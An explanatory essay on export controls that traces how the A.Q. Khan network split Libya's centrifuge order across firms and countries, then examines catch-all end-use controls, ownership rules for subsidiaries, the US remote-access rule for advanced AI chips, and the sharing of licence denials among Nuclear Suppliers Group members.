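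Libya took longer to become a customer. Khan offered its officials centrifuge technology in January 1984, but they thought the project was beyond the country's means, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. A deal around 1990 produced some designs and components before a UN embargo interrupted it, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya returned to the network in 1995. After receiving two centrifuges of a more advanced model in September 2000, it ordered 5,000 of them and later raised the order to 10,000. Pakistan's surplus could not fill an order that large, so the network had to have the parts made.

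### The Libyan order

Each centrifuge had about 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Albright and Hinderstein described roughly half a dozen key workshops that made or assembled them. A Malaysian firm, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), made stationary aluminium parts. Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies from imported subcomponents. Tradefin Engineering in South Africa built the equipment for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges and removing it. The IAEA traced the order to workshops, suppliers and middlemen in 13 countries.

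A typical part passed through several of those countries. A workshop imported the metal or subcomponents, made its part and sent it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, a document meant to name the goods' final user. Members of the network repackaged it there and shipped it to Libya. Some parts went through more than one workshop. For example, a Swiss workshop made the aluminium housing for the centrifuge motor and a Turkish one inserted the motor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010).

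Each contract was small compared with the whole. SCOPE's was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), an article published by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the CIA believed Libya had paid the network $100 million, and that Libyan officials replied that they thought the price was $200 million. SCOPE's share was therefore between 1.7 and 3.4 percent, so an auditor who ranked contracts by value would have had little reason to examine it first.

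### Did the Malaysian firm make 15 percent of the parts?

Albright and Hinderstein wrote that SCOPE supplied 15 percent of the components destined for Libya, but cited no source for the figure. It does not appear in the main public account of the firm's work, the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation on* (2004). The police did publish several numbers that allow a rough check.

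| What is counted | SCOPE | Whole order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of component, from the factory's records | 14 | about 100 | 14 percent |
| Types of component, from a later passage in the police report | 12 | about 100 | 12 percent |
| Parts listed from the shipment seized in October 2003 | 25,442 | about 1 million | 2.5 percent |
| Parts in four shipments, if all were that size | about 102,000 | about 1 million | 10 percent |

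The last row is an estimate, because the police did not publish the size of the three earlier shipments. The police also mentioned a delivery to Dubai in August 2002, before the first of the four shipments.

The seized shipment included 2,208 casings. If each machine takes one casing, and SCOPE made its other parts in the same proportions, an order for 10,000 machines would have required about 115,000 parts from the firm, or 11.5 percent of the total. This estimate leaves out the types of component that were in the factory's records but not in the seized shipment, so 15 percent is a plausible figure for SCOPE's share of the complete order. The police report gives less support to the idea that the firm had already delivered that many parts.

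The percentage also says little about the firm's importance. SCOPE made none of the rotating parts, which the police called vital to a centrifuge.

### What each party could see

SCOPE's metal supplier, a Singapore subsidiary of a German company, sold it 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes, an unremarkable purchase for a firm that made parts for cars and the oil industry. The police wrote that the metal was not controlled, but they seem to have inferred this partly because a German company had supplied it. The Institute for Science and International Security obtained hundreds of the supplier's documents. One invoice, from June 2002, included tubing that appears on international dual-use lists and usually requires a licence. An ordinary check against a control list should therefore have flagged at least one sale.

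SCOPE's staff saw more of the project. Tahir had told them that the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. He also sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, who ordered machines, supervised production and took back the drawings as soon as each component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The staff accepted this, understandably, since customers often have designs to protect. Staff also told the police that Tinner erased drawings from the factory's computer, and that he took its hard disk and his own personnel file when he left in October 2003. Taking the disk and the file was harder to explain, but by then the firm had shipped the parts.

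The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. This finding needs some caution because the firm belonged to the prime minister's son (Dawn, *Malaysian police report implicates Dr A.Q. Khan*, 2004). Opposition leader Lim Kit Siang called for an all-party inquiry so the public could trust the result. Albright and Hinderstein also thought the owners seemed unaware of the network's activities, but they relied on the same police investigation.

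Some people in other workshops did know. Johan Meyer of Tradefin admitted to South African prosecutors that he knew his equipment was for an enrichment plant. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer who worked on the South African part of the project, realised after two years that the customers must be in the Middle East. He was three years from retirement and feared losing his job and part of his pension if he went to the authorities, and looking foolish if the work turned out to be legal, according to an interview quoted from the journalist Steve Coll in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006). Geiges understood the work even though it was split up, and his silence had more to do with the risks of reporting it. A regulator could reduce those risks by protecting people who come forward and giving them somewhere to ask whether an order is legal.

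Malaysia's nuclear licensing law did not cover such components, so a licensing officer would have had no application to review and no grounds to stop the parts, even if the officer had recognised them. After the seizure, police showed photographs of the parts to experts at the Atomic Energy Licensing Board and a national research institute, who could not confirm that the parts came from a centrifuge. The board wrote that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components" and that nobody could identify the device without seeing a significant portion of it. But the experts had only photographs, and the Malaysian authorities had reason to stress how innocent the parts looked.

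South Africa and Turkey had stricter obligations because they belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. Albright and Hinderstein found that membership helped the network, because companies in those two countries could buy from other members with almost no checks on how they would use the goods. Exporters and officials elsewhere assumed that South Africa and Turkey were enforcing their own rules.

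Customs officers in Malaysia could see aluminium parts leaving for a trading company in Dubai. The police found no SCOPE document that mentioned Libya. In Dubai's free zone, officers had few meaningful controls to apply. For the last leg, the network left the cargo off the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004). An officer who relied on that list would not have known there was anything to inspect.

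IAEA inspectors could see little of the trade. Under the basic rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries reported their nuclear material, such as uranium, but not purchases of centrifuge components. A newer agreement, the Additional Protocol, also requires reports on exports of specialised nuclear equipment, but Malaysia had not signed it. Signing might not have helped much, because a government can report only what it knows about its exporters' goods, and members of the network lied about what they were exporting.

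Intelligence services had the widest view because they could follow people, payments and ships across borders and had informers who knew what the parts were for. By September 2000, British analysts had noted that the network was expanding to mass-produce components, and by March 2002 they knew about production in Malaysia. A licensing or customs officer reviewing a single order had none of this information.

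### Why no single file showed an enrichment plant

Khan's associates had split the purchase by part, by person and by stage of production. The supplier's file recorded unmachined metal. SCOPE's file recorded finished parts, but at most 14 of about 100 types. A Turkish workshop's file covered electrical equipment that could drive many kinds of machine, and a shipper's file listed boxes bound for Dubai. A reviewer could have examined any one of these files thoroughly without finding a centrifuge, though the network was buying parts for 10,000.

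A running total of SCOPE's output would have shown only a large number of aluminium parts. To identify the plant, someone would have had to combine the files of several firms in several countries and compare them with a list of a centrifuge's components. The network had such a list in its complete drawings and manufacturing instructions. The governments of countries with enrichment plants also had experts who knew the components, but these experts did not see the orders, which were handled by people without that knowledge.

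Each approval could also make the next one easier. SCOPE's staff saw no reason to worry about metal that a well-established supplier was willing to sell. Exporters trusted South African and Turkish buyers because their governments had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If each reviewer treats an earlier approval as evidence that an order is harmless, several weak checks may catch little more than one would. The reviewer needs to know what the earlier check covered and whether anyone verified the buyer's explanation.

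The orders still gave some warning. Anyone could have asked why a Dubai trading company wanted tens of thousands of precision parts, or which oil company would use them, without recognising a centrifuge. Checking the answer would have been much easier than reconstructing the whole plant.

### The seizure of the BBC China's cargo

US intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, and Western agencies later had informers inside it. Urs Tinner may have been one of them. Some reports date his work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors date the formal relationship to 2003. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that in March 2002 he was still making sure the aluminium was good enough, which suggests he was not yet trying to sabotage the parts.

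In 2003 US and British agents learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, would carry centrifuge parts from the Persian Gulf towards Libya. German authorities contacted the shipping company, and a US Navy ship escorted the vessel to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. It reached Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October. By one account RUSI cited, US and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. They removed five, which held SCOPE's parts in wooden boxes with the company's logo.

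If the officials already had the container numbers, they did not need to search the ship, but they could miss anything their informers had not told them about. The ship was carrying at least one more container of centrifuge components, which reached Libya in March 2004, three months after the country renounced its weapons programme. The Libyans reported it, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) recorded its arrival in a footnote.

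Accounts differ on where those components came from, but Turkey is more likely than Malaysia. According to Business Recorder, an expert familiar with the IAEA's investigation told Reuters that workers in Turkey had assembled them. Albright and Hinderstein also described Turkish parts that the United States and its allies failed to intercept. The Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004) reported instead that the container came from Malaysia. Tahir also told the police that a Turkish supplier's aluminium castings and a dynamo had been on the same ship and that nobody had stopped them. He said that two weeks after the seizure he arranged to send another Turkish supplier's electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai, and nobody stopped that either.

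The South African equipment took longer to find. After the seizure, someone there allegedly received a text message that said "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all" (Mail & Guardian, 2006). Police still found the equipment intact when they raided the workshop in September 2004, almost a year after the seizure in Taranto. Albright and Hinderstein thought that publicity about the ship had led other members of the network to destroy important evidence. A reviewer who stops one part of a split purchase should expect whoever is behind it to find out, and should try to identify the other parts first.

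Although the seizure was incomplete, it gave the US and British governments physical proof to use in their secret talks with Libya, which announced in December 2003 that it would give up its programme. The seizure's effect on that decision is disputed. The White House thought it might have been a factor, while some IAEA officials believed that the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi had told the Americans about the shipment himself, as a sign of good faith.

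It is also unclear how close Libya was to a working plant. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that it could have assembled one in about four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. But in January 2004 IAEA inspectors found the components for the advanced centrifuges in unopened boxes, and Libya had received no rotating parts for them. Tradefin had tried to make the rotors and failed. The network had the most trouble with rotors, which take rare skill to make, while the easiest parts to buy were those that many factories could make. A regulator who can examine only a few components closely should therefore begin with those that few firms can make and few honest buyers need.

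### Why the network lasted so long

Khan bought and sold nuclear technology for more than two decades. Albright and Hinderstein attributed this partly to the export control system, which left each country to set and enforce its own rules. The network placed work in countries with capable factories but weak laws or little knowledge of nuclear technology, and sent most of the goods through Dubai. On this view, the checks failed because they were divided by country and by type of goods, so none covered the whole purchase.

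According to the Arms Control Association's article, US policy was mainly to blame because American officials knew a great deal about Khan and chose not to act. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, wrote to President Carter that "our security policy toward Pakistan cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". The Reagan administration then obtained a $3.2 billion aid package for Pakistan and a six-year waiver of nuclear sanctions.

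Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was intercepting messages from German and Swiss firms that wanted to sell to Pakistan's programme. Congress passed a law in 1985 to punish Pakistan if it had a nuclear weapon. A former deputy director of the CIA said that Pakistan had the bomb by 1987, but the government did not apply the law until 1990, after Soviet forces had left Afghanistan. American officials also avoided formally acknowledging Turkey's role, because doing so would have required them to cut off military aid to a NATO ally.

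This evidence is strong for the years when Khan was buying for Pakistan. The US government knew the buyer, the purpose and many of the sellers, so a better view of the orders would probably have changed little. The evidence is weaker for his sales to other countries. Western agencies suspected Pakistani help to Iran by the early 1990s, and IAEA inspectors found evidence in the mid-1990s that Khan had offered help to Iraq. But intelligence on these sales was intermittent until about 2000, and the clues are easier to recognize in hindsight. Still, if the United States had acted against Khan's suppliers in the 1980s, he would have had a smaller network to offer Iran and Libya.

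The Libyan order combined both problems. Malaysian officials had no law to apply and no reason to suspect SCOPE. The intelligence services knew about the network but held back to learn its full extent and what it was selling to other countries. The first large deliveries of advanced centrifuge components reached Libya in December 2002, nine months after British analysts had learned about production in Malaysia. The cargo in Taranto was the factory's fourth shipment.

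The delay was better justified than the earlier inaction. By waiting, the agencies identified more of the network, and the missing rotors limited what Libya could do with the parts it received. But the agencies could not rule out that another supplier would deliver the rotors. Anyone who watches a split purchase to learn more should decide beforehand which part must not get through, and stop the purchase before that part arrives.

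Outsiders may never establish how much the Pakistani government knew. Khan was arrested in early 2004, confessed and received a conditional pardon. Pakistan did not let foreign officials question him in person, yet Washington repeatedly praised its cooperation and said it had no evidence of official involvement, according to *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks* (Kerr, 2005). By then the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Much of the public account of the Libyan order depends on what Tahir told the Malaysian police, who detained him in May 2004. By June 2008 Malaysian officials had recommended his release, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

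A third problem, consistent with both explanations, was the lack of legal power to stop unlisted goods. The United States had already connected electrical components bound for Pakistan with the nuclear programme when it told Turkey about them, but Turkey said it could not stop them. In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that all its members should adopt catch-all controls to cover such goods.

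## Controlling unlisted items by their end use

A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has told the exporter, that the item is meant for a weapons programme or another prohibited use.

### Why a longer list is not enough

Most entries on a control list describe goods by their performance, so a buyer can order a model that falls just short of the specification. If an entry covers machines accurate to 5 micrometres or better, a machine accurate to 6 needs no licence and may do much the same work. The regulator can change the entry to 6, but then buyers can order machines accurate to 7, and a larger number of honest customers will need licences.

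Other goods have no specification worth listing. In *WMD Nonproliferation*, an analysis of the Obama administration's export reforms, Shaw reports that North Korean organisations linked to missile programmes have shown interest in tanker trucks and power shovels. A government that listed such vehicles would have to license much of the trade in construction equipment.

In the 1970s, US export controls were among the broadest in the world, but officials still found that weapons programmes could use common goods that needed no licence. *“Catch All” Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department analyst, describes how the country shortened its control list as the Cold War ended. The department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By 2000, more than 95 percent of US exports were on no control list, so a catch-all control could in principle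 apply to nearly everything the country sold abroad.

### How catch-all controls spread

The first US catch-all dates from the early 1980s and covered only nuclear uses. It allowed the government to refuse exports connected, directly or indirectly, with making nuclear weapons, reactors or fuel. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, US officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The government responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the catch-all to those weapons. It also prohibited Americans from knowingly assisting such programmes, even with goods from another country, so a consultant who never exports anything can break the rule.

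The catch-all also made it easier to shorten the list further. In a trial review during the Obama reforms, officials concluded that they could decontrol 74 percent of the items in the military list's category for tanks and military vehicles, or move them to the less restrictive dual-use list. Some observers feared that important technology would go uncontrolled. Shaw replied that a maker of brake pads would still need to check its customers, because restrictions on weapons-related buyers apply whether or not the product is listed.

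Many other countries adopted catch-alls later. In May 2004, the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that its members should adopt them. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the decision also commits members to consider whether the goods fall just below a listed specification, and what they know about the recipient country's other imports. Considering other imports helps against splitting by part, because the licensing officer has to look beyond the order under review.

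A few weeks earlier, on 28 April, the UN Security Council had adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member, including countries such as Malaysia that were outside the suppliers' group, to maintain effective export controls and to make it a crime to help non-state groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. Albright and Hinderstein expected uneven results, because some developing countries thought such duties should come from a negotiated treaty and many lacked the means to write and enforce the laws. Malaysia did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010, and the Philippines followed in 2015, according to Aoi's *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (2016).

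### What the exporter has to know

A catch-all needs a trigger, since no government could review every unlisted export. US and EU law both use the exporter's knowledge as a trigger, but they treat suspicion differently. The table compares the EU rule, Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), with the US weapons catch-all as Nilsson described it.

| What the exporter has | United States | European Union |
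|---|---|---|
| Official notice about the end use or end user | Must apply for a licence | Must apply for a licence |
| Actual knowledge of a prohibited use | Must apply for a licence | Must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| Reason to believe or suspect it | Must apply, because "know" includes having reason to believe | Must apply only if the member state has adopted such a rule |

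The bottom row matters most, because a dishonest buyer is unlikely to tell the seller what the goods are for. In the EU, exporters in different member states can have different duties even when they have the same doubts about the same customer.

Article 4 applies to goods intended "in their entirety or in part" for a prohibited use, so it covers them even if the item is only one ordinary component of a weapon or most of the shipment is for legitimate use. The article covers fewer uses than the name "catch-all" suggests. It includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, but it applies to conventional arms mainly when the buyer's country is under an arms embargo. Without an embargo, an unlisted component for an ordinary tank may need no licence. Article 9 allows member states to control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights.

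The US government publishes red flags to help exporters recognise suspicious orders. These are signs that a buyer may not be what it claims to be. Nilsson's example was an order from a small bakery for a high-performance computer. Both the bakery and the computer are ordinary, but the bakery has no apparent use for the computer.

Exporters complained early on that they did not know which buyers worried the government. Officials therefore began to "inform" them, either by writing to a company that asked about a proposed sale or by publishing the names of buyers of concern, which counts as notice to exporters. Notice removes most of the uncertainty about an exporter's duty. It also lets the government act on intelligence without explaining it, although a letter may reveal to the buyer that someone has noticed the order.

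The exporter then applies for a licence in the usual way. According to Nilsson, the reviewing agencies consider whether the item suits its stated use, how much it could contribute to a weapons programme, and how likely the buyer is to divert it. They also look at any assurances about its use, the licensing history of the exporter and the end user, and the importing country's non-proliferation record.

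### An order for 400 hydraulic cylinders

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer makes hydraulic cylinders that tip the beds of quarry trucks, and the cylinders are on no control list. A trading company new to the manufacturer orders 400 of them for a quarry that it says has 12 trucks. Each truck uses two cylinders, and a cylinder lasts about three years, so the quarry needs eight a year and the order would last 50 years.

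The manufacturer searches the government's list of restricted buyers and finds neither the trading company nor the quarry. But a 50-year supply is a red flag. There may be a good explanation, such as a plan to stock spare parts for a whole region, so the manufacturer asks who else will use the cylinders. If the trading company named several other quarries and they confirmed the plan, the manufacturer could reasonably go ahead. Instead, the trading company declines to name any and gives a freight warehouse as the delivery address.

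The manufacturer now has good reason to doubt the stated use but little reason to believe that the cylinders are for a weapon, since traders also hide their customers to keep the manufacturer from selling to those customers directly. The US weapons catch-all requires a connection with weapons, so a false or incomplete story alone may not trigger it. The manufacturer therefore asks the government.

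Officials find that the trading company shares a telephone number with a firm that buys for a missile programme, whose launch vehicles could use the cylinders. They inform the manufacturer by letter that this sale needs a licence. If the manufacturer applies, the agencies will probably refuse. The quantity does not match the quarry's needs, nobody has given a credible assurance about the final user, and the shared telephone number makes diversion likely. The cylinders would contribute little to a missile, but this favours approval only slightly because the buyer has hidden where they are going.

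None of these facts alone would have justified refusal. A large mining company might well need 400 cylinders, and a new trading company might have an honest order for eight. The manufacturer knew how many cylinders a quarry needs, and the government knew whose telephone number the buyer was using. The check worked because the manufacturer asked a question and passed on the answer.

The end-use control would have been less likely to work if the trading company had ordered 40 cylinders from each of ten manufacturers. Forty cylinders are a five-year supply, which is generous but believable. A red flag based on quantity is a kind of threshold, so splitting the order into smaller amounts can defeat it. The telephone number would still have revealed the buyer, but each manufacturer would have had less reason to ask the government about the order.

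### Relying on the seller

Splitting by part also has a cost for the buyer, because every additional seller is another person who may notice something. Suppose a buyer needs 20 unlisted components from 20 sellers, and each seller independently has a 10 percent chance of becoming suspicious and telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent.

If each seller's chance is only 2 percent, the figure falls to 33 percent. So getting sellers to ask questions a little more often could make detection much more likely. The real figure is probably lower, because the buyer chooses the sellers and can avoid firms known to be careful. The buyer can also use a cover story that satisfies most of the others. The staff of the Malaysian factory, for example, accepted that they were making parts for the oil and gas industry.

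The calculation also assumes that suspicious sellers report their suspicions. If a seller only declines the order, the buyer can try another. With three sellers of a component, each with a 10 percent chance of declining, the buyer would find a willing one 99.9 percent of the time. The EU duty to notify applies to goods that the exporter "proposes to export", so a firm that quietly drops the sale may no longer have anything to notify. In the United States, a firm that drops the sale has no export to seek a licence for. Both rules could therefore prevent one sale but leave the authorities unaware of the attempt. A regulator could ask firms to report suspicious enquiries, including those they turn down, though a duty with heavy penalties might produce the same flood of defensive reports as in banking.

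Sellers also have a commercial reason not to ask buyers how they will use the goods. A firm that asks may learn something that obliges it to seek a licence and wait weeks for an answer, while a competitor that didn't ask ships the goods. The US standard reduces the advantage of not asking, because an exporter who ignores obvious warnings may still have had reason to believe that the goods were for a weapon. But to enforce the standard, someone must show afterwards what the seller should have noticed.

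### The record and the cost

Nobody has published a good count of the exports that catch-alls have stopped. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) has the closest figures for the EU, which cover 2024. National authorities refused 487 applications that year, worth €0.2 billion, or 0.01 percent of the value of the EU's goods exports. That total includes listed items, so refusals under catch-alls must have been fewer. Authorities also granted 18,549 individual licences, so the refusal rate was about 2.6 percent if every refused application was for an individual licence.

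In the Commission's breakdown by type of item, a category for unlisted and other items made up 8 percent of the value of individual and general licences. Those licences covered 44 percent of the €77.6 billion of authorised trade, so the category was worth about €2.7 billion, or roughly 0.1 percent of EU goods exports. Global licences, which let one exporter ship a type of item to several users or countries, covered 47 percent of authorised trade, but the Commission could not break them down by item because practices differ among member states.

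These numbers suggest that authorities review a very small share of unlisted exports, but they don't measure how well the controls work. The controls may have their biggest effect on orders that never reach a licensing officer, because the seller turns them down or the buyer doesn't dare to place them. An earlier summary, the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s approach to export controls of dual-use items* (2025), found that both authorisations and denials had risen since 2021 and described this as a sign of increased scrutiny, though more denials could also reflect more applications. Reported violations of the dual-use rules rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties from 122 to 144, while staff numbers remained stable. It is unclear whether exporters broke the rules more often or authorities detected more violations.

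A government could learn much more by publishing how many exporters it informed, how many of them then applied, and how many of those applications it refused. It could also get some idea of what the catch-all misses by sampling unlisted exports and checking where the goods went.

The burden on exporters is just as uncertain. Nilsson acknowledged that catch-alls had sometimes burdened both government and industry, but gave no figure. The US government estimates that an application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. But most of the work is checking orders that never need an application. A company that ships 10,000 orders a year and spends two minutes checking each buyer would spend about 333 hours on these checks, enough time to complete more than 670 forms.

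Good information from the government can reduce this work. Before December 2010, a US company without expensive software had to search lists on several agencies' websites, each in its own format. Shaw gave the example of a vehicle parts manufacturer that receives an order from the Beijing Power Machinery Institute, which was then under US sanctions over missile proliferation. The company could easily have missed the one list that named the institute. The government then combined the lists into a single Consolidated Screening List, though larger exporters continued to use their own software. A combined list still doesn't help a company screen a buyer that nobody has listed.

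### Russia since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition that now has 39 members introduced similar export controls. For direct sales to Russia, these controls rely less on what the seller knows. Governments have listed many more goods and restricted their sale to the whole country, so an exporter of a listed microchip does not have to work out whether a particular Russian buyer will put it in a missile.

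Russia can still buy goods through other countries, so the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan publish a common list of high-priority goods, identified by customs code, that it seeks for its weapons. Many are ordinary electronic components. Exporters and banks can use the list to decide which orders from buyers outside Russia to question most closely. This is a useful compromise between licensing every microchip and expecting sellers to be equally suspicious of everything.

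The EU has had to keep adjusting its controls. In 2024 it adopted three sanctions packages that, among other things, restricted more goods based on battlefield information and targeted firms outside Russia with links to its military industry. That September the Commission published guidance, agreed with the G7 countries, to help companies recognise evasion. Equipment recovered from the battlefield shows which components the controls failed to stop. But this evidence arrives late, and a count of recovered components doesn't show how many others the controls kept out or made more expensive.

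A seller will find it hard to judge a trading company in a third country. The company may be too new to have a record, and its country may have plenty of legitimate demand for the same goods. The European Union can respond by restricting sales of particular goods to the whole country, through a lengthy procedure. The EU must first inform the country's government of its preliminary findings and seek its views, and the Council decides only after a final attempt at persuasion. This protects honest importers from a hasty ban, but it also gives traders time to move their business elsewhere.

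### Subsidiaries of listed firms

A control on named buyers works well against splitting by part, because it applies to whatever they order. It is weak against splitting by person, because a firm the government has restricted by name can buy through a subsidiary with a different name.

The US Treasury's sanctions office has long dealt with this by treating a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own at least half of it. The Commerce Department's export restrictions did not extend to subsidiaries in the same way until September 2025, when its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule to close what Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025) called a loophole. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more firms on the bureau's lists of restricted buyers and military end users. Thompson Hine's *White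 House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explained that the bureau adds the owners' shares together.

Suppose two listed firms own 30 percent and 25 percent of a trading company. Their combined share is 55 percent, so the rule covers the company. If one of them transfers 6 percent to an unlisted partner, the total falls to 49 percent and the rule no longer covers the company. The partner may hold the shares on the listed firm's behalf, but an exporter would have to find that out. Adding shares together works only for owners whose connection is known, so splitting can defeat the 50 percent threshold too.

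The rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade agreement with China, although the suspension applies to affiliates in every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the same truce. As of early December 2026, the bureau's restrictions on listed buyers therefore apply only to the firms and addresses on its lists, as Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* described. Exports to a listed firm's subsidiary may still need a licence for other reasons, such as the type of goods or a known weapons use.

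The bureau estimated that the first year's suspension would mean about 245 fewer licence applications, according to Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50% affiliate ownership rule*. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly 30,500 it processed in 2025. At 29.7 minutes each, the forms would take about 121 hours. The main burden was probably tracing owners, which Fenwick said was difficult for businesses without ready access to ownership information. A count of applications omits that work, as well as any sales to affiliates that exporters might have abandoned without applying.

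The government suspended the rule to help trade negotiations, before anyone could learn much about how well it worked. The Congressional Research Service noted that a 2018 law already requires licensing procedures to examine foreign ownership of the firm receiving the goods. But that requirement helps only if someone applies for a licence, and a seller who doesn't know about the owner has less reason to apply.

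### AI chips and rented computing power

Advanced AI chips are on the US control list, so the US can control them without a catch-all. But a company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country and use the chips there without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said a new rule would stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way. "Super intelligence" is the rule's term for artificial intelligence.

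The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. Washington requires these checks for advanced chips even though it has suspended the broader rule on affiliates.

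The same rule requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. As with transshipment to Russia, the government has resorted to restricting whole countries because it doubts that sellers can identify every dishonest buyer. This burdens honest buyers in the five countries, although the exemption reduces the burden for American firms.

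The end-use control also has a threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) put at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which are networked to work as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by putting half of a shared system in another building. But on this description, the rule counts computing power by data centre, not by customer. A restricted company could therefore rent slightly less than the limit from each of five unconnected operators and use about 3,800 chips' worth of computing power without any one operator reaching the threshold. Detecting this would require adding up the customer's use across all five.

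The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. These systems are common, and the bureau considers them less dangerous. But the exemption also gives customers a reason to describe other work as a recommender system, and the same chips can often do both. An operator may be able to see how much computing power a customer is using without knowing what it is used for.

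Unlike the manufacturer of hydraulic cylinders, who loses control of the goods once they leave the factory, a data centre operator keeps the chips and can stop providing the service. The rule therefore requires a licence if a data centre later begins to supply restricted customers above the threshold, even if the chips' present holder was not involved in the original export. Data centres that were already supplying such customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

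## Pooling records across banks, suppliers and states

When a company rents computing power from five unconnected data centres, no operator can calculate the company's total use, because each has records only of its own sales. The company's purpose is also hard to judge, because the strongest evidence is often the combination of orders, which no operator sees.

Suppose a weapons programme needs three types of industrial equipment, and 2 percent of ordinary manufacturers buy each type in a given year. A supplier of one type has little reason to worry about a new customer. If ordinary firms' purchases of the three types were unrelated, only one firm in 125,000 would buy all three (0.02³). The real share would be higher, since a firm that works with metal may well need several of them. But someone who could see all three suppliers' records would still have far fewer buyers to question than any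 one supplier would.

Reviewers can share only their refusals or suspicions, record every transaction in a shared log, as pharmacies do for pseudoephedrine, or send every request to one body for a decision. Governments have tried the first and third approaches for nuclear exports.

### Sharing refusals but not approvals

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, and each decides its own export licences. The group was inactive between 1978 and 1991, when Khan was buying for Pakistan. In 1992 its members agreed to notify each other when they refuse to license a dual-use export, and to consult the refusing government before approving such an item themselves, according to the group's account of its work, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research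 group, calls this the "no undercut policy". A buyer whom Germany has refused can still apply in Italy, but Italian officials will know about the refusal and must consult Germany before approving the sale.

Sharing denial notices works against a buyer who tries one country after another for the same item, but it does much less against one who splits the purchase by part. Suppose a buyer needs 12 controlled items for a plant and orders two from each of six countries, with a believable explanation every time. No government refuses an order, so there are no denial notices to share, even though together the six governments have approved every controlled item the plant needs.

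Albright and Hinderstein therefore argued in 2005 that members should also share their approvals of key items, and that the IAEA should receive notice of both denials and approvals. Governments and inspectors could then estimate what a country could make, and might learn of a secret programme earlier. Albright and Hinderstein thought reports on dual-use goods would be more useful than reports on specialised nuclear equipment, which smugglers usually disguise. Dual-use goods are more likely to go through a licensing office, even if the buyer lies about their use, and inspectors can compare the licence records with what they find.

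Governments may share only refusals partly because approvals are much more numerous. A record of every approval would be very large and would mostly list harmless trade. Limiting it to key items would make it manageable, but someone would have to choose the items well. The record would also omit goods that needed no licence, such as the Malaysian factory's centrifuge parts. It might have been more useful for the controlled goods that Turkish and South African workshops bought from other members.

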